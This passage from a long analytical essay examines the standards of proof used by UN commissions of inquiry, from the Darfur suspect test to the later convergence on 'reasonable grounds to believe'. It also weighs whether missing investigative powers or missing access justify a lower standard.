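| Provisional detention (Rule 40 *bis*) | A reliable and consistent body of material tending to show the same |
| Indictment | A prima facie case |
| Conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |

Using their test, the commissioners identified 51 suspects. Ten were senior officials in the central government, 17 were local officials, 14 were Janjaweed, seven were rebels and three were foreign army officers acting in a personal capacity. The evidence included witness accounts, police reports, court decisions and hospital records. Investigators had checked crime scenes against witnesses' accounts but had not taken signed witness statements.

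Single eyewitnesses had identified many other members of the Janjaweed as leading or joining attacks. The commissioners left these people out of the 51 but put their names in the file of evidence for a future prosecutor. So they seem to have wanted more than one eyewitness before they considered the test met, at least for the Janjaweed, even though the test sounds easy to satisfy. They called the result an assessment of possible suspects that would "pave the way" for a prosecutor's investigations.

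### How later commissions changed the Darfur test

According to OHCHR, the Timor-Leste commission used the Darfur test in 2006, and the Guinea commission used a variant in 2009 to decide whether individuals were responsible for violations. The Guinea commissioners required "independently verified evidence" that would "demonstrate" that a person may reasonably be suspected of taking part in a crime, which is more demanding than requiring evidence that only tends to show it. Even so, meeting either test established only that suspicion was reasonable. Both commissions nevertheless published suspects' names, whereas the Darfur commissioners had kept their list sealed.

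The Congo mapping report of August 2010 applied the Darfur formula to events. The material had to tend to show "that an incident or event did happen".

This small change made the test somewhat stricter. The Darfur version hedges twice: the evidence *tends* to show that someone *may be suspected*. The Congo version keeps only the first hedge. In the village case, a commission using the Darfur wording would ask whether anyone might reasonably suspect the colonel. Using the Congo wording, it would ask whether there was evidence that soldiers had attacked the village, and it could answer without accusing anyone by name. The Congo investigators still called their standard "reasonable suspicion", although their definition no longer mentions suspicion.

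The Syria commission then renamed its standard but left the test almost unchanged. It called the standard "reasonable suspicion" in its first report, in November 2011, and "reasonable grounds to believe" in its second, in February 2012. Under both names, it required reliable evidence, consistent with other information, that an incident had occurred.

The definitions give no reason to think that the commission raised its standard between November and February, or that its February findings were firmer, although the later label suggests a higher standard. The commissioners may have regarded the two names as interchangeable, much as the International Criminal Court's judges had treated reasonable suspicion and reasonable grounds as equivalent in the al-Bashir case.

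In 2014, the North Korea commission added to this formula that the evidence must give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe that the conduct occurred. It applied the test to patterns of conduct as well as single incidents. Its version is probably a little stricter than the Syria commission's, because evidence can indicate that an incident occurred without giving a prudent person reason to believe it did.

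The tests for Darfur, Timor-Leste, the Congo, Syria and North Korea all require a "reliable body" of material, evidence or information that is consistent with something else. Five teams are unlikely to have chosen such an odd phrase independently, so some presumably copied it. The phrase probably comes from Rule 40 *bis*, which refers to a "reliable and consistent body of material". If so, the North Korea commission took half of its standard from a rule about detaining suspects and half from Judge Sidhwa's explanation of what an indictment required. Neither source concerned whether a commission should tell the public that an event had happened.

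### Gaza, the flotilla and Libya

Three inquiries from the same period did not use the Darfur formula. The UN mission on the Gaza conflict, which reported in 2009, relied on corroboration. It asked whether, in all the circumstances, it had "sufficient information of a credible and reliable nature" to make a finding of fact. This phrase describes the kind of information the mission wanted but not how much of it was enough. Unlike the El Salvador commission, which had also used the word "sufficient", the mission did not define it, so commissioners could have used the phrase whether they required near certainty or only a suspicion.

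OHCHR quotes the Gaza test immediately after the Syria and North Korea tests but does not say which standard it falls under. That seems right, because the wording of the test does not make this clear.

In 2010 another mission investigated the Israeli attack on a flotilla carrying humanitarian aid to Gaza. It decided matters on the "preponderance and quality of the evidence", so that all its members "felt sure of their conclusions". OHCHR classifies this as the balance of probabilities. The first half of the test supports that classification, since "preponderance of the evidence" is the usual American name for the civil standard.

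The second half instead suggests a stricter standard than more likely than not. People do not normally say they are sure of something they think is 55% likely. In English criminal trials, judges tell juries that they must be sure of the defendant's guilt before they convict. The mission also wanted every member to be satisfied, so one doubtful member could in principle have prevented a finding the others thought probable.

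The two halves are compatible if the members of the flotilla mission meant that they were sure the evidence favoured each conclusion. The first judges in the al-Bashir case had trouble with the same ambiguity. But the mission's members wrote that they were sure of their *conclusions*, and a plain reading is that they were confident the events had happened as they described them. If so, "balance of probabilities" understates the standard they applied, and a reader who relied on OHCHR's classification would give the mission's findings less credit than its members intended.

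The Libya commission also used the balance of probabilities, but only in its second report. The first, in June 2011, had no explicit standard. In the second, in March 2012, the commissioners explained that they were assessing on a "balance of probabilities" whether a violation had occurred, and were not seeking evidence that would support a criminal conviction. OHCHR lists commissions by the year they were created, so it calls this one "Libya (2011)", although the standard comes from the 2012 report.

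The Human Rights Council received the 2012 reports on Libya and Syria at the same session. The Libya commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities. The Syria commission used reasonable grounds to believe, which is usually ranked as a lower standard, so the same evidence could have supported a finding about Syria but not about Libya. Governments comparing the reports would have had to read the paragraphs on method to notice the difference.

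### Which standard was the most common?

OHCHR wrote in 2015 that commissions had adopted the balance of probabilities less often than reasonable suspicion or reasonable grounds. Stephen Wilkinson, whose study the Geneva Academy published in 2014, classified most of his case studies as using the balance of probabilities. The commissions' reports are vague enough to allow both claims, even though the claims seem to conflict.

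Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of cases, as Wilkinson did not look only at UN missions. But the nine examples that OHCHR quotes could support both results. Going by label, four count as reasonable suspicion (Darfur, Timor-Leste, Guinea and the Congo), two as reasonable grounds (Syria and North Korea), and two as balance of probabilities (the flotilla and Libya). The Gaza mission is unclear. This count agrees with OHCHR, with six missions using the lower standards and two using the balance of probabilities.

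The count changes if it includes only tests for whether events happened and classifies inquiries by what the commissioners asked for instead of the label. Timor-Leste and Guinea drop out because the tests OHCHR quotes for them concern individuals. Darfur moves to the group that required the balance of probabilities or something higher, because its commissioners took a judicial approach to violations and weighed the government's account against the evidence from victims. The Gaza mission could reasonably go in that group too, on the view that information is "sufficient" for a finding only if it makes the finding probable. That group then has four inquiries and the other has three. Adding the El Salvador commission, which is not among OHCHR's nine examples, makes it five to three.

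If a prudent person believes only what is more likely true than not, the Syria and North Korea commissions could also be counted as requiring that level of proof. Only the Congo exercise would then have used a lower standard.

| Way of counting | Below the balance of probabilities | Balance of probabilities or higher |
|---|---|---|
| By label, OHCHR's nine examples (Gaza unclear) | 6 | 2 |
| By what the test required, events only | 3 | 4 |
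| The same, with El Salvador | 3 | 5 |
| The same, if prudent belief means more likely than not | 1 | 7 |

The point holds even if Wilkinson did not count in exactly this way. What a person classifying standards of proof thinks commissions ought to do may also affect how he reads a vague phrase. The Geneva Academy (2011) had already published the record of a meeting on commissions of inquiry, which recommended the balance of probabilities as the starting point. Someone who agreed would find it natural to read "sufficient information" as a version of that standard.

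OHCHR's count is the better guide to the words commissions used. It is less useful for judging how sure the commissioners were, because it lists the Darfur report under a test that the commission applied only to suspects. It also puts the flotilla mission, whose members felt sure, at the same level as the Libya commission, which asked only what was more likely. To judge how much evidence supports a finding, a reader needs to know how the test was worded and what kind of claim it applied to.

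| Body | Year of report | Wording of the standard | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador Truth Commission | 1993 | "Overwhelming", "substantial" or "sufficient" evidence | The finding in each case, with a stricter test of reliability for named individuals |
| Commission of Experts on the former Yugoslavia | 1994 | None in its account of its methods; mixed phrases such as "strongly appear" and "tends to confirm" | No stated object |
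| Darfur commission | 2005 | "An approach proper to a judicial body" | Legal classification of violations, including genocide |
| Darfur commission | 2005 | Reliable material tending to show that a person "may reasonably be suspected" | Identifying suspects for a sealed list |
| Timor-Leste commission | 2006 | Same as the Darfur test for suspects | Identifying suspects |
| Gaza mission | 2009 | "Sufficient information of a credible and reliable nature" | Findings of fact |
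| Guinea commission | 2009 | "Independently verified evidence" that a person "may reasonably be suspected" | Responsibility of individuals |
| Congo mapping exercise | 2010 | "Reasonable suspicion": reliable material tending to show that an event "did happen" | Incidents |
| Gaza flotilla mission | 2010 | "Preponderance and quality of the evidence", with all members feeling "sure" | All matters the mission decided |
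| Libya commission, first report | 2011 | None explicit | No stated object |
| Syria commission, first report | 2011 | "Reasonable suspicion" | Incidents |
| Syria commission, second report | 2012 | "Reasonable grounds to believe", with almost the same test | Incidents |
| Libya commission, second report | 2012 | "Balance of probabilities" | Whether a violation had occurred |
| North Korea commission | 2014 | "Reasonable grounds", judged by an "ordinarily prudent person" | Incidents and patterns of conduct |

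## The 2015 UN guidance and the practice that followed

The 2015 OHCHR guide covers the standard of proof in a little over a page, most of it quoted from earlier inquiries.

### What OHCHR recommended

OHCHR sets aside only the criminal standard, because commissions do not have to establish guilt as courts do. It notes that most commissions have used reasonable suspicion or reasonable grounds, but it gives no argument for preferring either.

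The page's one clear recommendation is that commissions should state their standard of proof in their methods of work, and refer to it and explain it in their report. A commission would be following the guidance if it chose the balance of probabilities and explained what that meant, but not if it wrote "reasonable grounds" with no explanation.

OHCHR also writes that the standard "may depend" on the information a commission can get. This could mean that past commissions adjusted their standards to the information they had, or that future ones are free to do so. The phrase also leaves open which way the standard should move, though most readers will assume that less access means a lower one. A commission that hears only one side might reasonably want more evidence before it makes a finding. The El Salvador commissioners thought that relying on secret testimony obliged them to be more careful.

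The advice on timing is hard to reconcile with this sentence. OHCHR tells commissioners to begin their work by agreeing on detailed terms of reference that include the standard of proof. At that point they may know whether the government will let them in, but they can't know how many witnesses will come forward or what evidence a defector will bring.

Fixing the standard early is still worthwhile because it keeps commissioners from choosing a standard for the finding it would produce. Suppose the commissioners in the village case finish their interviews and think it 45% likely that soldiers burned the village. If they can still choose between reasonable suspicion and the balance of probabilities, that choice decides whether they accuse the army. Commissions have changed their standards partway through. The Libya commission, for example, adopted the balance of probabilities between its first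 report and its second. There is no sign that it did so to reach a particular result, but readers have no way to check.

OHCHR's guidance is slightly inconsistent about where commissions should state the standard of proof. On the page about the standard, OHCHR tells them to state it in their methods of work. The later list of what the methods of work should contain covers sources, verification, confidentiality and consent, but not the standard, which appears instead in the list for the terms of reference.

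A larger gap is that the page covers only the standard for "a finding of fact". A commission also has to decide whether the facts amount to a violation, whether the violation is an international crime, and who is responsible. OHCHR lists these as separate questions but does not say whether the same standard applies to all of them. Some of the page's quotations are about individual suspects and others are about events, so a commission could cite them to support using either one standard or several.

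OHCHR wanted the guide to help commissions apply "a consistent methodology based on best practice", though it also warned that every investigation is different. A lawyer with a few weeks to draft a new commission's terms of reference will probably read the guide for the consistent methodology. The lawyer may then treat a sentence about what most commissions have done as a recommendation, even though OHCHR did not write it as one.

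### Rival advice

Lawyers had been asking UN fact-finders to adopt common standards of proof since at least 1982. In a study for the Geneva Academy published before the OHCHR guide, Stephen Wilkinson argued that commissions should start from the balance of probabilities and label findings with different degrees of certainty. His later *Finding the Facts* (2014) drew on interviews with practitioners to describe the dilemmas they faced over standards of proof and the handling of information, and suggested policies for dealing with them.

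Labels would help readers pick out a commission's strongest findings. Suppose a commission publishes a hundred findings, and is 95% sure of each of sixty and 60% sure of each of the other forty. On average, three of the sixty and sixteen of the forty will be false. If every finding carries the same phrase, "reasonable grounds to believe", a prosecutor who wants to start with the strongest cases can't tell which they are. With labels, she could start with the sixty.

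Labels have drawbacks too. Commissioners who agree that soldiers burned a village may argue for days about whether the evidence is "substantial" or merely "sufficient". A government can dismiss any finding below the top grade as an admission of doubt. Journalists may drop the labels, so that headlines present weak and strong findings alike. These problems don't seem bad enough to justify withholding what the commissioners already know about the strength of their evidence, although a commission with six weeks to write its report might reasonably disagree.

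A commission that started from the balance of probabilities could still report something it thought less than 50% likely, but would have to call it a suspicion.

The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *HPCR Advanced Practitioner's Handbook on Commissions of Inquiry* appeared in March 2015, shortly after the OHCHR guide. Its drafters built a database of more than fifty missions, chose fifteen for closer study, and interviewed people who had served on them. The handbook advises a commission to decide what level of certainty it needs, and to remember that it lacks the mandate and resources to reach the standard of many criminal courts. It doesn't recommend any of the three lower standards over the others.

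They found, however, that practitioners tend to use the standards interchangeably, so a mission that works on "reasonable grounds" and one that works on the "balance of probabilities" may require the same amount of evidence. If that is right, a commission that followed Wilkinson's advice on the starting point might change its wording without changing any of its findings. It also makes labelled findings more attractive, since a commission that grades its findings has to separate the strong ones from the weak ones, whatever it calls its minimum standard.

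The two guides even disagree about whether the 2010 mission on the Gaza flotilla had a standard of proof. OHCHR lists it under the balance of probabilities. The Harvard drafters list its report as having no explicit standard, and quote a different passage, in which the mission found the facts "established to its satisfaction". They warn that such wording leaves readers unsure how certain the findings are. Wilkinson made a similar complaint about nearly the same phrase, used by a separate flotilla panel set up by the Secretary-General.

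The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative is more specific, advising a commission to say when its evidence falls short and giving examples. A commission on Bahrain wrote that it had too little evidence to conclude that one death resulted from excessive force. The first Libya report found that humanitarian units had been attacked but could not establish whether the attacks were intentional. Investigators in Kyrgyzstan could not identify an incendiary device but thought some of the burning was too intense for a petrol bomb to be a likely cause.

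These passages serve part of the purpose of labelled findings. The Libya commissioners separated a fact they could establish from one they could not, and the Kyrgyzstan investigators judged something unlikely without claiming to know the answer.

Another set of recommendations, the *Siracusa Guidelines for International, Regional and National Fact-Finding Bodies* (2013), drew on contributions from more than eighty experts. It asks commissions to adopt one plan for their operations and another for their investigation, covering priorities and methods. One of its two editors, M. Cherif Bassiouni, had chaired the Yugoslavia commission when it finished its report in 1994 and the Libya commission when it wrote its first report in 2011. Neither report stated a standard of proof.

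### The 2018 guidance on individuals

The Human Rights Council and other UN bodies increasingly wanted investigations to identify those responsible. They had asked this in some form of half the investigations created since 2011. Nine mandates included a direct request, and eight more referred to clarifying responsibility or ensuring accountability. OHCHR's *Who's Responsible?* (2018) explains how to collect information about such people and what to do with it. It sets out minimum steps for every investigation and further steps for investigations with enough time and staff.

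The practice of naming people is older than most of the commissions. The General Assembly asked the Commission on Human Rights for a list of people believed to be responsible for apartheid, and in 1984 the Commission published more than 300 names.

In the foreword to *Who's Responsible?*, OHCHR tells investigators to respect the presumption of innocence and the right to a fair trial, as well as victims' rights to the truth and to a remedy. These rights can conflict. Relatives of the men shot in the village may want to know which colonel was in charge, but he has had no chance to question his accusers. OHCHR therefore treats publishing a name as a separate decision. A commission can identify a military unit and leave out its commander, or pass his name confidentially to someone who can investigate further.

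This adds a point missing from the 2015 page on the standard of proof, that meeting the standard is not by itself a sufficient reason to publish. The harm of a mistake depends on what the commission does with the finding. If the commissioners think it 70% likely that the colonel ordered the attack, they might put his name on a sealed list and still be right to leave it out of the report.

The Harvard text describes a stricter custom, in which missions do not publicly identify alleged perpetrators at all. However, its example of a clearly stated standard of proof comes from the Timor-Leste commission, which did publish names.

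### Practice since 2015

After 2015, UN inquiries largely settled on one standard of proof. Ali and colleagues studied twelve reports that ten UN missions published between June 2015 and September 2020, and all twelve used "reasonable grounds to believe". Two of the missions covered Gaza, and the others covered Sri Lanka, Libya, Eritrea, Syria, Burundi, Myanmar, South Sudan and Yemen.

This is strong evidence of what the Human Rights Council's investigators do, but it is not a full survey. Ali and colleagues were interested in photographs, satellite images and social media, so they chose reports that used digital evidence. They also looked only at missions set up by the Human Rights Council or OHCHR. A commission on the Central African Republic, which the Security Council created in December 2013, was outside their sample but used the same standard.

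The commissions often explained their choice of standard by citing one another. In June 2015, the commission on the 2014 Gaza conflict cited the previous year's North Korea report. In 2016, the Eritrea commission wrote that its standard was consistent with that of other commissions. By 2018 and 2019, according to Ali and colleagues, the missions on Burundi, South Sudan and the Gaza protests were calling reasonable grounds the "consistent practice" of UN fact-finding bodies.

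The Council's later investigators have continued to use the "reasonable grounds" standard. The fact-finding mission on Libya, which worked from 2020 to 2023, concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that state security forces and militias had committed crimes against humanity. The bodies investigating Sudan, Ukraine and Iran also use the standard. The Iran investigators applied it in September 2026 when they reported on American conduct in Iran.

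#### A stricter test for genocidal intent

The commission on the Occupied Palestinian Territory and Israel departed from the pattern in September 2025, when it concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. It applied the reasonable grounds standard to the acts, such as killing members of the group. For intent, it adopted the test that the International Court of Justice had used in a case between Bosnia and Serbia, and concluded that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference from the evidence. Israel rejected the report.

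No rule required the commission to go this far. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, requires a degree of certainty close to the criminal standard in genocide cases, and the "only reasonable inference" test follows from that. A court would apply the same test to a war crime it had to infer from circumstances. The appeals judges in the al-Bashir case held that the test does not apply to an arrest warrant, and by the same logic it does not apply to a commission working on reasonable grounds.

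The commission may have wanted to show that its conclusion would meet the test a court would use, which makes sense when such a case is already before the International Court of Justice. But the report therefore uses two standards, and a reader who knows only that the commission worked on "reasonable grounds" would think it claimed less about Israel's intent than it did. The report also has the same ambiguity as the first al-Bashir decision. The commission could have meant that intent was the only reasonable inference, or it could have meant to make the weaker claim that it had reasonable grounds to think so.

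#### What the label leaves out

Commissions now mostly follow OHCHR's one clear recommendation by routinely stating their standard of proof. How much this helps readers is less certain. Jacobs (2020), in *Limitations of Using Fact-Finding Reports in Criminal Proceedings*, points out that commissions often report a government's refusal to cooperate but often leave unclear whether the missing information led them to withhold any finding.

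Jacobs was writing about Myanmar. In the International Criminal Court Prosecutor's July 2019 request to open an investigation there, nearly 500 of the 775 footnotes referred to reports by fact-finders or civil society groups. Jacobs complains that the judges who approved the request did not explain how they had assessed these reports, and seem to have taken findings in them at face value.

The judges needed only a "reasonable basis" to let the investigation begin, which is the lowest of the court's standards. A claim that a UN mission had found reasonable grounds to believe should normally meet that standard, provided the mission weighed its evidence well. Jacobs objects that the judges could not know whether the mission had done so without looking at the evidence, and a statement of the standard at the front of a report does not provide that evidence.

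### Investigators of chemical weapons

The "reasonable grounds" standard has also spread to investigators outside the human rights system. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans these weapons, and its inspectors are mostly chemists, engineers and munitions specialists. Two bodies connected with the OPCW have investigated who used chemical weapons in Syria, using different standards of proof.

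The Security Council created the earlier one, a joint mechanism of the UN and the OPCW, in August 2015. Its leaders graded evidence as "overwhelming", "substantial" or "sufficient", the same three words the El Salvador commission used in 1993. In August 2016 they reported that they had sufficient information to conclude that Syrian military helicopters had dropped toxic chemicals on two towns, Talmenes and Sarmin, and that Islamic State had used mustard agent at Marea.

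The joint mechanism's leaders took the words of the El Salvador scale but redefined its lowest grade, "sufficient". In El Salvador, it meant that more evidence supported a finding than contradicted it. The mechanism's leaders described it as credible and reliable evidence on which they could make a finding, without specifying how much was enough. In October 2017 they wrote that they were "confident" that Syria was responsible for releasing sarin at Khan Shaykhun, although "confident" is not a grade on the scale.

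Russia then blocked the renewal of the mechanism's mandate. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states told the organisation to identify attackers itself, and it set up an Investigation and Identification Team. In April 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once at Ltamenah in March 2017. It justified the standard partly by citing the practice of international fact-finding bodies and commissions of inquiry.

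The change fits OHCHR's remark that the standard may depend on the information available. The Security Council had required Syria to cooperate with the joint mechanism, whose investigators went to Damascus. Syria refused to deal with the later team. But that team had laboratory results, munition fragments and expert modelling, far more physical evidence than most human rights commissions get, so it could have graded its findings too. Given the reason it offered, it may simply have adopted the wording that had become normal by then.

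In response to the team's report, the OPCW's executive council demanded that Syria declare the facilities used for the Ltamenah attacks. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its right to vote. No court tested the finding against a stricter standard before the suspension.

| Investigators | Date of report | Standard | How they explained or varied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on the 2014 Gaza conflict | June 2015 | Reasonable grounds | Cited the North Korea commission |
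| OHCHR investigation on Libya | February 2016 | Reasonable grounds | Information had to lead a prudent person to believe the incident occurred |
| UN and OPCW joint mechanism on Syria | August 2016 | "Overwhelming", "substantial" or "sufficient" evidence | Used the El Salvador commission's labels with a vaguer bottom grade |
| Commission on the Gaza protests | March 2019 | Reasonable grounds | Referred to "consistent practice" |
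| OPCW Investigation and Identification Team | April 2020 | Reasonable grounds | Pointed to commissions of inquiry |
| Fact-finding mission on Libya | March 2023 | Reasonable grounds | No departure |
| Commission on the Occupied Palestinian Territory and Israel | September 2025 | Reasonable grounds | Only reasonable inference for genocidal intent |

### Did commissions copy the standard?

All ten missions in the period that Ali and colleagues studied chose the reasonable grounds standard. If each had decided independently, with a 60% chance of choosing it, all ten would have chosen it only about 0.6% of the time. If the case for the standard were so strong that each had a 95% chance of choosing it, all ten would have done so about 60% of the time. But 95% looks too high, because commissioners with much the same task picked several different standards before 2015, so copying explains the agreement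 more easily.

The practice could easily have passed from one inquiry to another through the people and offices they shared. Paulo Sérgio Pinheiro chaired the Timor-Leste commission and later the Syria commission. Luc Côté was executive director of the Timor-Leste commission and then of the Congo mapping exercise. All three bodies used the Darfur commission's phrase about a "reliable body" of material or evidence. OHCHR carried out two of the ten later missions, those on Sri Lanka and Libya.

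OHCHR also helps to start nearly all the others. *Evaluation of the Project to Reinforce OHCHR's Capacity to Support Investigative Bodies* (Johnson, Turner and colleagues, 2023) describes how. The Human Rights Council had created 38 investigative bodies in 16 years. At first OHCHR lent them its own staff for up to three months at a time. As year-long mandates became normal, it had to recruit, and since May 2020 a special unit has sent a start-up team to work with newly appointed commissioners. A full secretariat averages about 18 people and takes four and a half to five months to assemble. The terms of reference are due long before that, so the start-up team probably contributes to them.

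However, commissioners don't always keep using the standard they know from earlier work. Hina Jilani served on the Darfur commission and then on the 2009 Gaza mission, which used a different test. Philippe Kirsch, a former president of the International Criminal Court, knew the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" from arrest warrants, yet he chaired the Libya commission that chose the balance of probabilities.

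Johnson and colleagues also found that secretariats were hiring more people from outside OHCHR, and that some had set up "firewalls" to limit contact with OHCHR staff working on the same country. The standards did not start to drift apart, which suggests that habits among OHCHR's staff are not the whole explanation. But newcomers can copy from published reports as easily as experienced staff can, and the OHCHR guide puts the model wordings on facing pages.

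Another finding by Johnson and colleagues suggests that the investigative bodies copied their standard of proof from earlier examples. OHCHR had no authoritative policy on how to combine human rights work with criminal investigation, and the bodies took different approaches. Yet nearly all of them adopted the same standard of proof, for which there were published examples to follow. The comparison is only suggestive, because combining the two kinds of work is a harder question and Johnson and colleagues were evaluating OHCHR's support rather than standards of proof.

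The standard varies little with circumstances, which is the strongest sign that commissions were not adjusting it to the information they could get. If they had been, those with good access should sometimes have chosen a higher standard. The inquiries on South Sudan, Ukraine, Myanmar and Burundi all used reasonable grounds, although the South Sudan commissioners could visit the country and the Ukraine commission has worked in Ukraine with the government's help, while Myanmar and Burundi kept investigators out.

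Copying the standard of earlier commissions lets a commission with little time spend it on work that only it can do. An inherited standard is also harder to dismiss as one invented to convict a particular government, and it makes reports comparable, which the 2012 reports on Libya and Syria were not. But the balance of probabilities would have brought the same advantages if every commission had copied that instead. "Consistent practice" is therefore a reason for the next commission to use the same standard as the last, but it is little evidence that the standard is at the right level. Commissioners have given other reasons for the level, namely that they cannot compel evidence, often cannot enter the territory, and are not a court.

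## Whether missing powers and missing access justify a lower standard

The Darfur commissioners said they used a low standard of proof for identifying suspects because their powers were limited. According to the United Nations report, they could not subpoena witnesses, order searches or seizures, or ask a judge for an arrest warrant. They could rely only on the duty of the Sudanese government and the rebels to cooperate.

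### The argument from missing powers

The argument has four steps:

1. A commission cannot force anyone to testify or hand over documents, and it cannot search buildings.
2. There will therefore be true claims that it cannot prove to the level a criminal court requires.
3. If it insisted on that level anyway, a government could avoid a finding by hiding the evidence.
4. A commission should therefore use a lower standard.

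Commissions do lack these powers, and they lose evidence as a result. In November 2004 Sudan's First Vice-President promised the Darfur commissioners the minutes of the security committees in the region. The three state governors then told them that no minutes existed, although reliable sources told the commission otherwise. The Defence Minister promised records of the use of military aircraft and helicopter gunships since February 2003, but the commissioners received only an incomplete set after several more requests. With the power to search government offices, they might have found the rest.

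A high standard can also reward obstruction. The International Criminal Court has no police force and depends on governments for much of its evidence. In December 2014 its Prosecutor dropped the charges against Uhuru Kenyatta, then president of Kenya, for lack of evidence, after complaining that his government had withheld records. If those records would have proved the case, the obstruction worked. The court still requires proof beyond reasonable doubt in such cases, and it should, because a conviction harms an innocent defendant just as much when a government has hidden documents.

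The conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the other three steps, because thin evidence explains why a commission will rarely be certain without showing that less certainty is enough for a finding. A football referee whose view was blocked can be excused for not knowing whether there was a foul, but the blocked view doesn't give the referee any more reason to award a penalty.

A made-up example shows why the argument is appealing. Suppose a commission investigates 100 alleged attacks by an army. With the power to compel evidence, it is 95% sure of 40 allegations, 60% sure of 20, and gives the other 40 a 5% chance of being true. Without that power, it is 90% sure of 20, 60% sure of 40, and gives the other 40 a 25% chance. Either way, its estimates imply that about 52 are true.

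| Powers | Standard | True findings | False findings | True claims left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can compel evidence | 85% | 38 | 2 | 14 |
| Can compel evidence | 50% | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Cannot compel evidence | 85% | 18 | 2 | 34 |
| Cannot compel evidence | 50% | 42 | 18 | 10 |

Lowering the standard would give the commission without powers 24 more true findings and 16 more false ones. The commission with powers would get 12 more true findings and 8 more false ones. Both would add two false findings for every three true ones. The strict standard looks much worse for the commission without powers, because it leaves out 34 true claims, compared with 14 for the other commission, but the difference is only that it faces the same trade more often. Commissioners who would refuse that trade if they had search warrants have no reason to accept it without them.

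#### Silence also has victims

A defender of the lower standard can reply that people may also be harmed when a commission makes no finding. In the invented village, the families of the dead would get no acknowledgement, the soldiers might burn the next village, and the government would cite the lack of a finding as proof of its innocence.

This is a good reply, but it's a different argument. It gives a reason to treat missing a true claim as a more serious error, which does lower the threshold, but that reason applies equally to a commission with full powers. False findings also do harm. If insurgents burned the village, a false finding against the army would give the families the wrong answer and leave the insurgents free to do it again.

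Poor access does matter in one respect. If a country is so closed that nobody else will ever investigate, the commission's failure to make a finding may be final, which makes that failure more serious. But nobody will correct a false finding either, so a false finding is more serious too. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

### Gaps that the accused did not cause

The concern that a higher standard would reward obstruction applies only to evidence that the accused party withheld, but much of the evidence that commissions lack is missing for other reasons.

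The Darfur commissioners complained about their three-month deadline and small staff as well as their limited powers. Their 13 experts split into three teams to cover a region about the size of the United Kingdom, with some six million people, and the commission also had to review more than 20,000 pages of material. Sudan had set neither the deadline nor the budget. If commissioners lower the standard of proof because the UN saved money by giving them too few people, the accused face a greater risk of wrongful findings.

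The commission on the Central African Republic had even fewer staff. Harwood reports that six months into its one-year mandate, it had five investigators, no chief of investigations and no legal adviser. It met 198 victims in six refugee camps in four days, and concluded that it could not properly investigate sexual violence there because it had no time to win their trust. It recommended that investigators with more time and money take up the task, which seems better than making findings from brief interviews with people who did not yet trust the investigators. The Yugoslavia commission had to cancel exhumations when its mandate ended early.

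Harwood also cites the legal scholar Federica D'Alessandra, who thinks some of the bodies that created commissions deliberately understaffed them, to appear concerned about human rights without getting unwelcome results. If she is right, a lower standard might make the problem worse, since those bodies could get a full set of findings without paying for a proper investigation.

Sometimes third parties hold the missing evidence. The North Korea commission used commercial satellite images to confirm where prison camps were. It asked for sharper images from governments with better satellites but didn't get them, apparently because of security restrictions.

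Lowering the standard for a whole report also lowers it for findings against parties that did not obstruct the inquiry. The Darfur rebels never refused the commission access to areas they controlled, although they handed over fewer documents than the commission had expected. The commission still applied the same low standard to them as to government officials.

### The argument from closed borders

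A commission shut out of a country can't examine graves, inspect prisons or interview people who stayed behind. If it insists on strong proof, a government can prevent findings by refusing visas, so it may seem reasonable for the commission to accept weaker proof. The UN Human Rights Council's 2014 report on North Korea, for example, records that the government did not respond to the commission's repeated requests for access and information.

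This argument has the same gap as the one about powers. Exclusion also creates a separate problem, because it affects which witnesses a commission meets as well as how many.

Eritrea complained that the commission investigating it had relied mostly on 550 anonymous people, including refugees, who did not represent Eritreans in general. Harwood answers that Eritrea had barred the commission from the country. Eritrea was therefore to blame for the one-sided sample, but that does not make the sample any more representative.

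In the village case, people who fled from soldiers probably crossed the border to the refugee camp, while people who fled from insurgents may have gone to a town that the army held. If each side burned five of the ten villages in the district, investigators who could visit only the camp would still hear mostly about soldiers. They should therefore be less confident in what six refugees tell them than in the same accounts from a mixed group. If they then lower the standard because they were denied access, they may undo that correction.

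Getting into the country doesn't always solve this. In El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, a government official gave money to displaced people and urged them not to talk to the Darfur commission. Others reported that the authorities had sent infiltrators into the camps. In December 2004 about 23 vehicles drove into the Abu Shouk camp, and the drivers shouted "We killed your fathers, your brothers". Refugees in another country can often speak more freely than people in a camp like that.

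Commissions have also become better at investigating countries from outside. The North Korea commission held public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington. The Syria commission interviewed people inside the country by telephone and Skype, and the Eritrea commission found many detention sites on satellite images. OHCHR notes that a lack of cooperation has not stopped commissions from reaching conclusions. This is some evidence that closed borders are less of an obstacle than they appear, but perhaps not much, because some commissions may have reached their conclusions only by accepting a lower standard.

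### Did commissions with less access use lower standards?

In recent years, commissions have mostly used the same standard however much access they had. Standards varied more in inquiries up to 2015, so those inquiries are a better test of whether commissions used lower standards when governments shut them out.

| Inquiry | Year of report | Access and cooperation | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darfur | 2005 | Visited twice and moved around with few refusals; did not get some government records | Very low test for suspects; judicial approach to violations |
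| Gaza conflict | 2009 | Israel refused to cooperate; mission entered Gaza and held hearings there | "Sufficient" credible and reliable information |
| Gaza flotilla | 2010 | Israel refused to cooperate; passengers could testify abroad | Balance of probabilities, as OHCHR classifies it |
| Syria | 2012 | No entry | Reasonable grounds |
| Libya, second report | 2012 | Could not reach areas of fighting in 2011; the government it was investigating then fell | Balance of probabilities |
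| North Korea | 2014 | No entry and no reply to requests | Reasonable grounds |
| Central African Republic | 2014 | Entered, but some areas were too dangerous | Reasonable grounds |
| Eritrea | 2015 | No entry | Reasonable grounds |

As expected, the Libya commission used a higher standard than the commissions on Syria and North Korea, which could not enter those countries. According to the UN Human Rights Council's 2012 report on Libya, the commission was set up in March 2011, when Muammar Gaddafi was still in power. By the time it published its second report, he was dead and the government with the most reason to obstruct it no longer existed.

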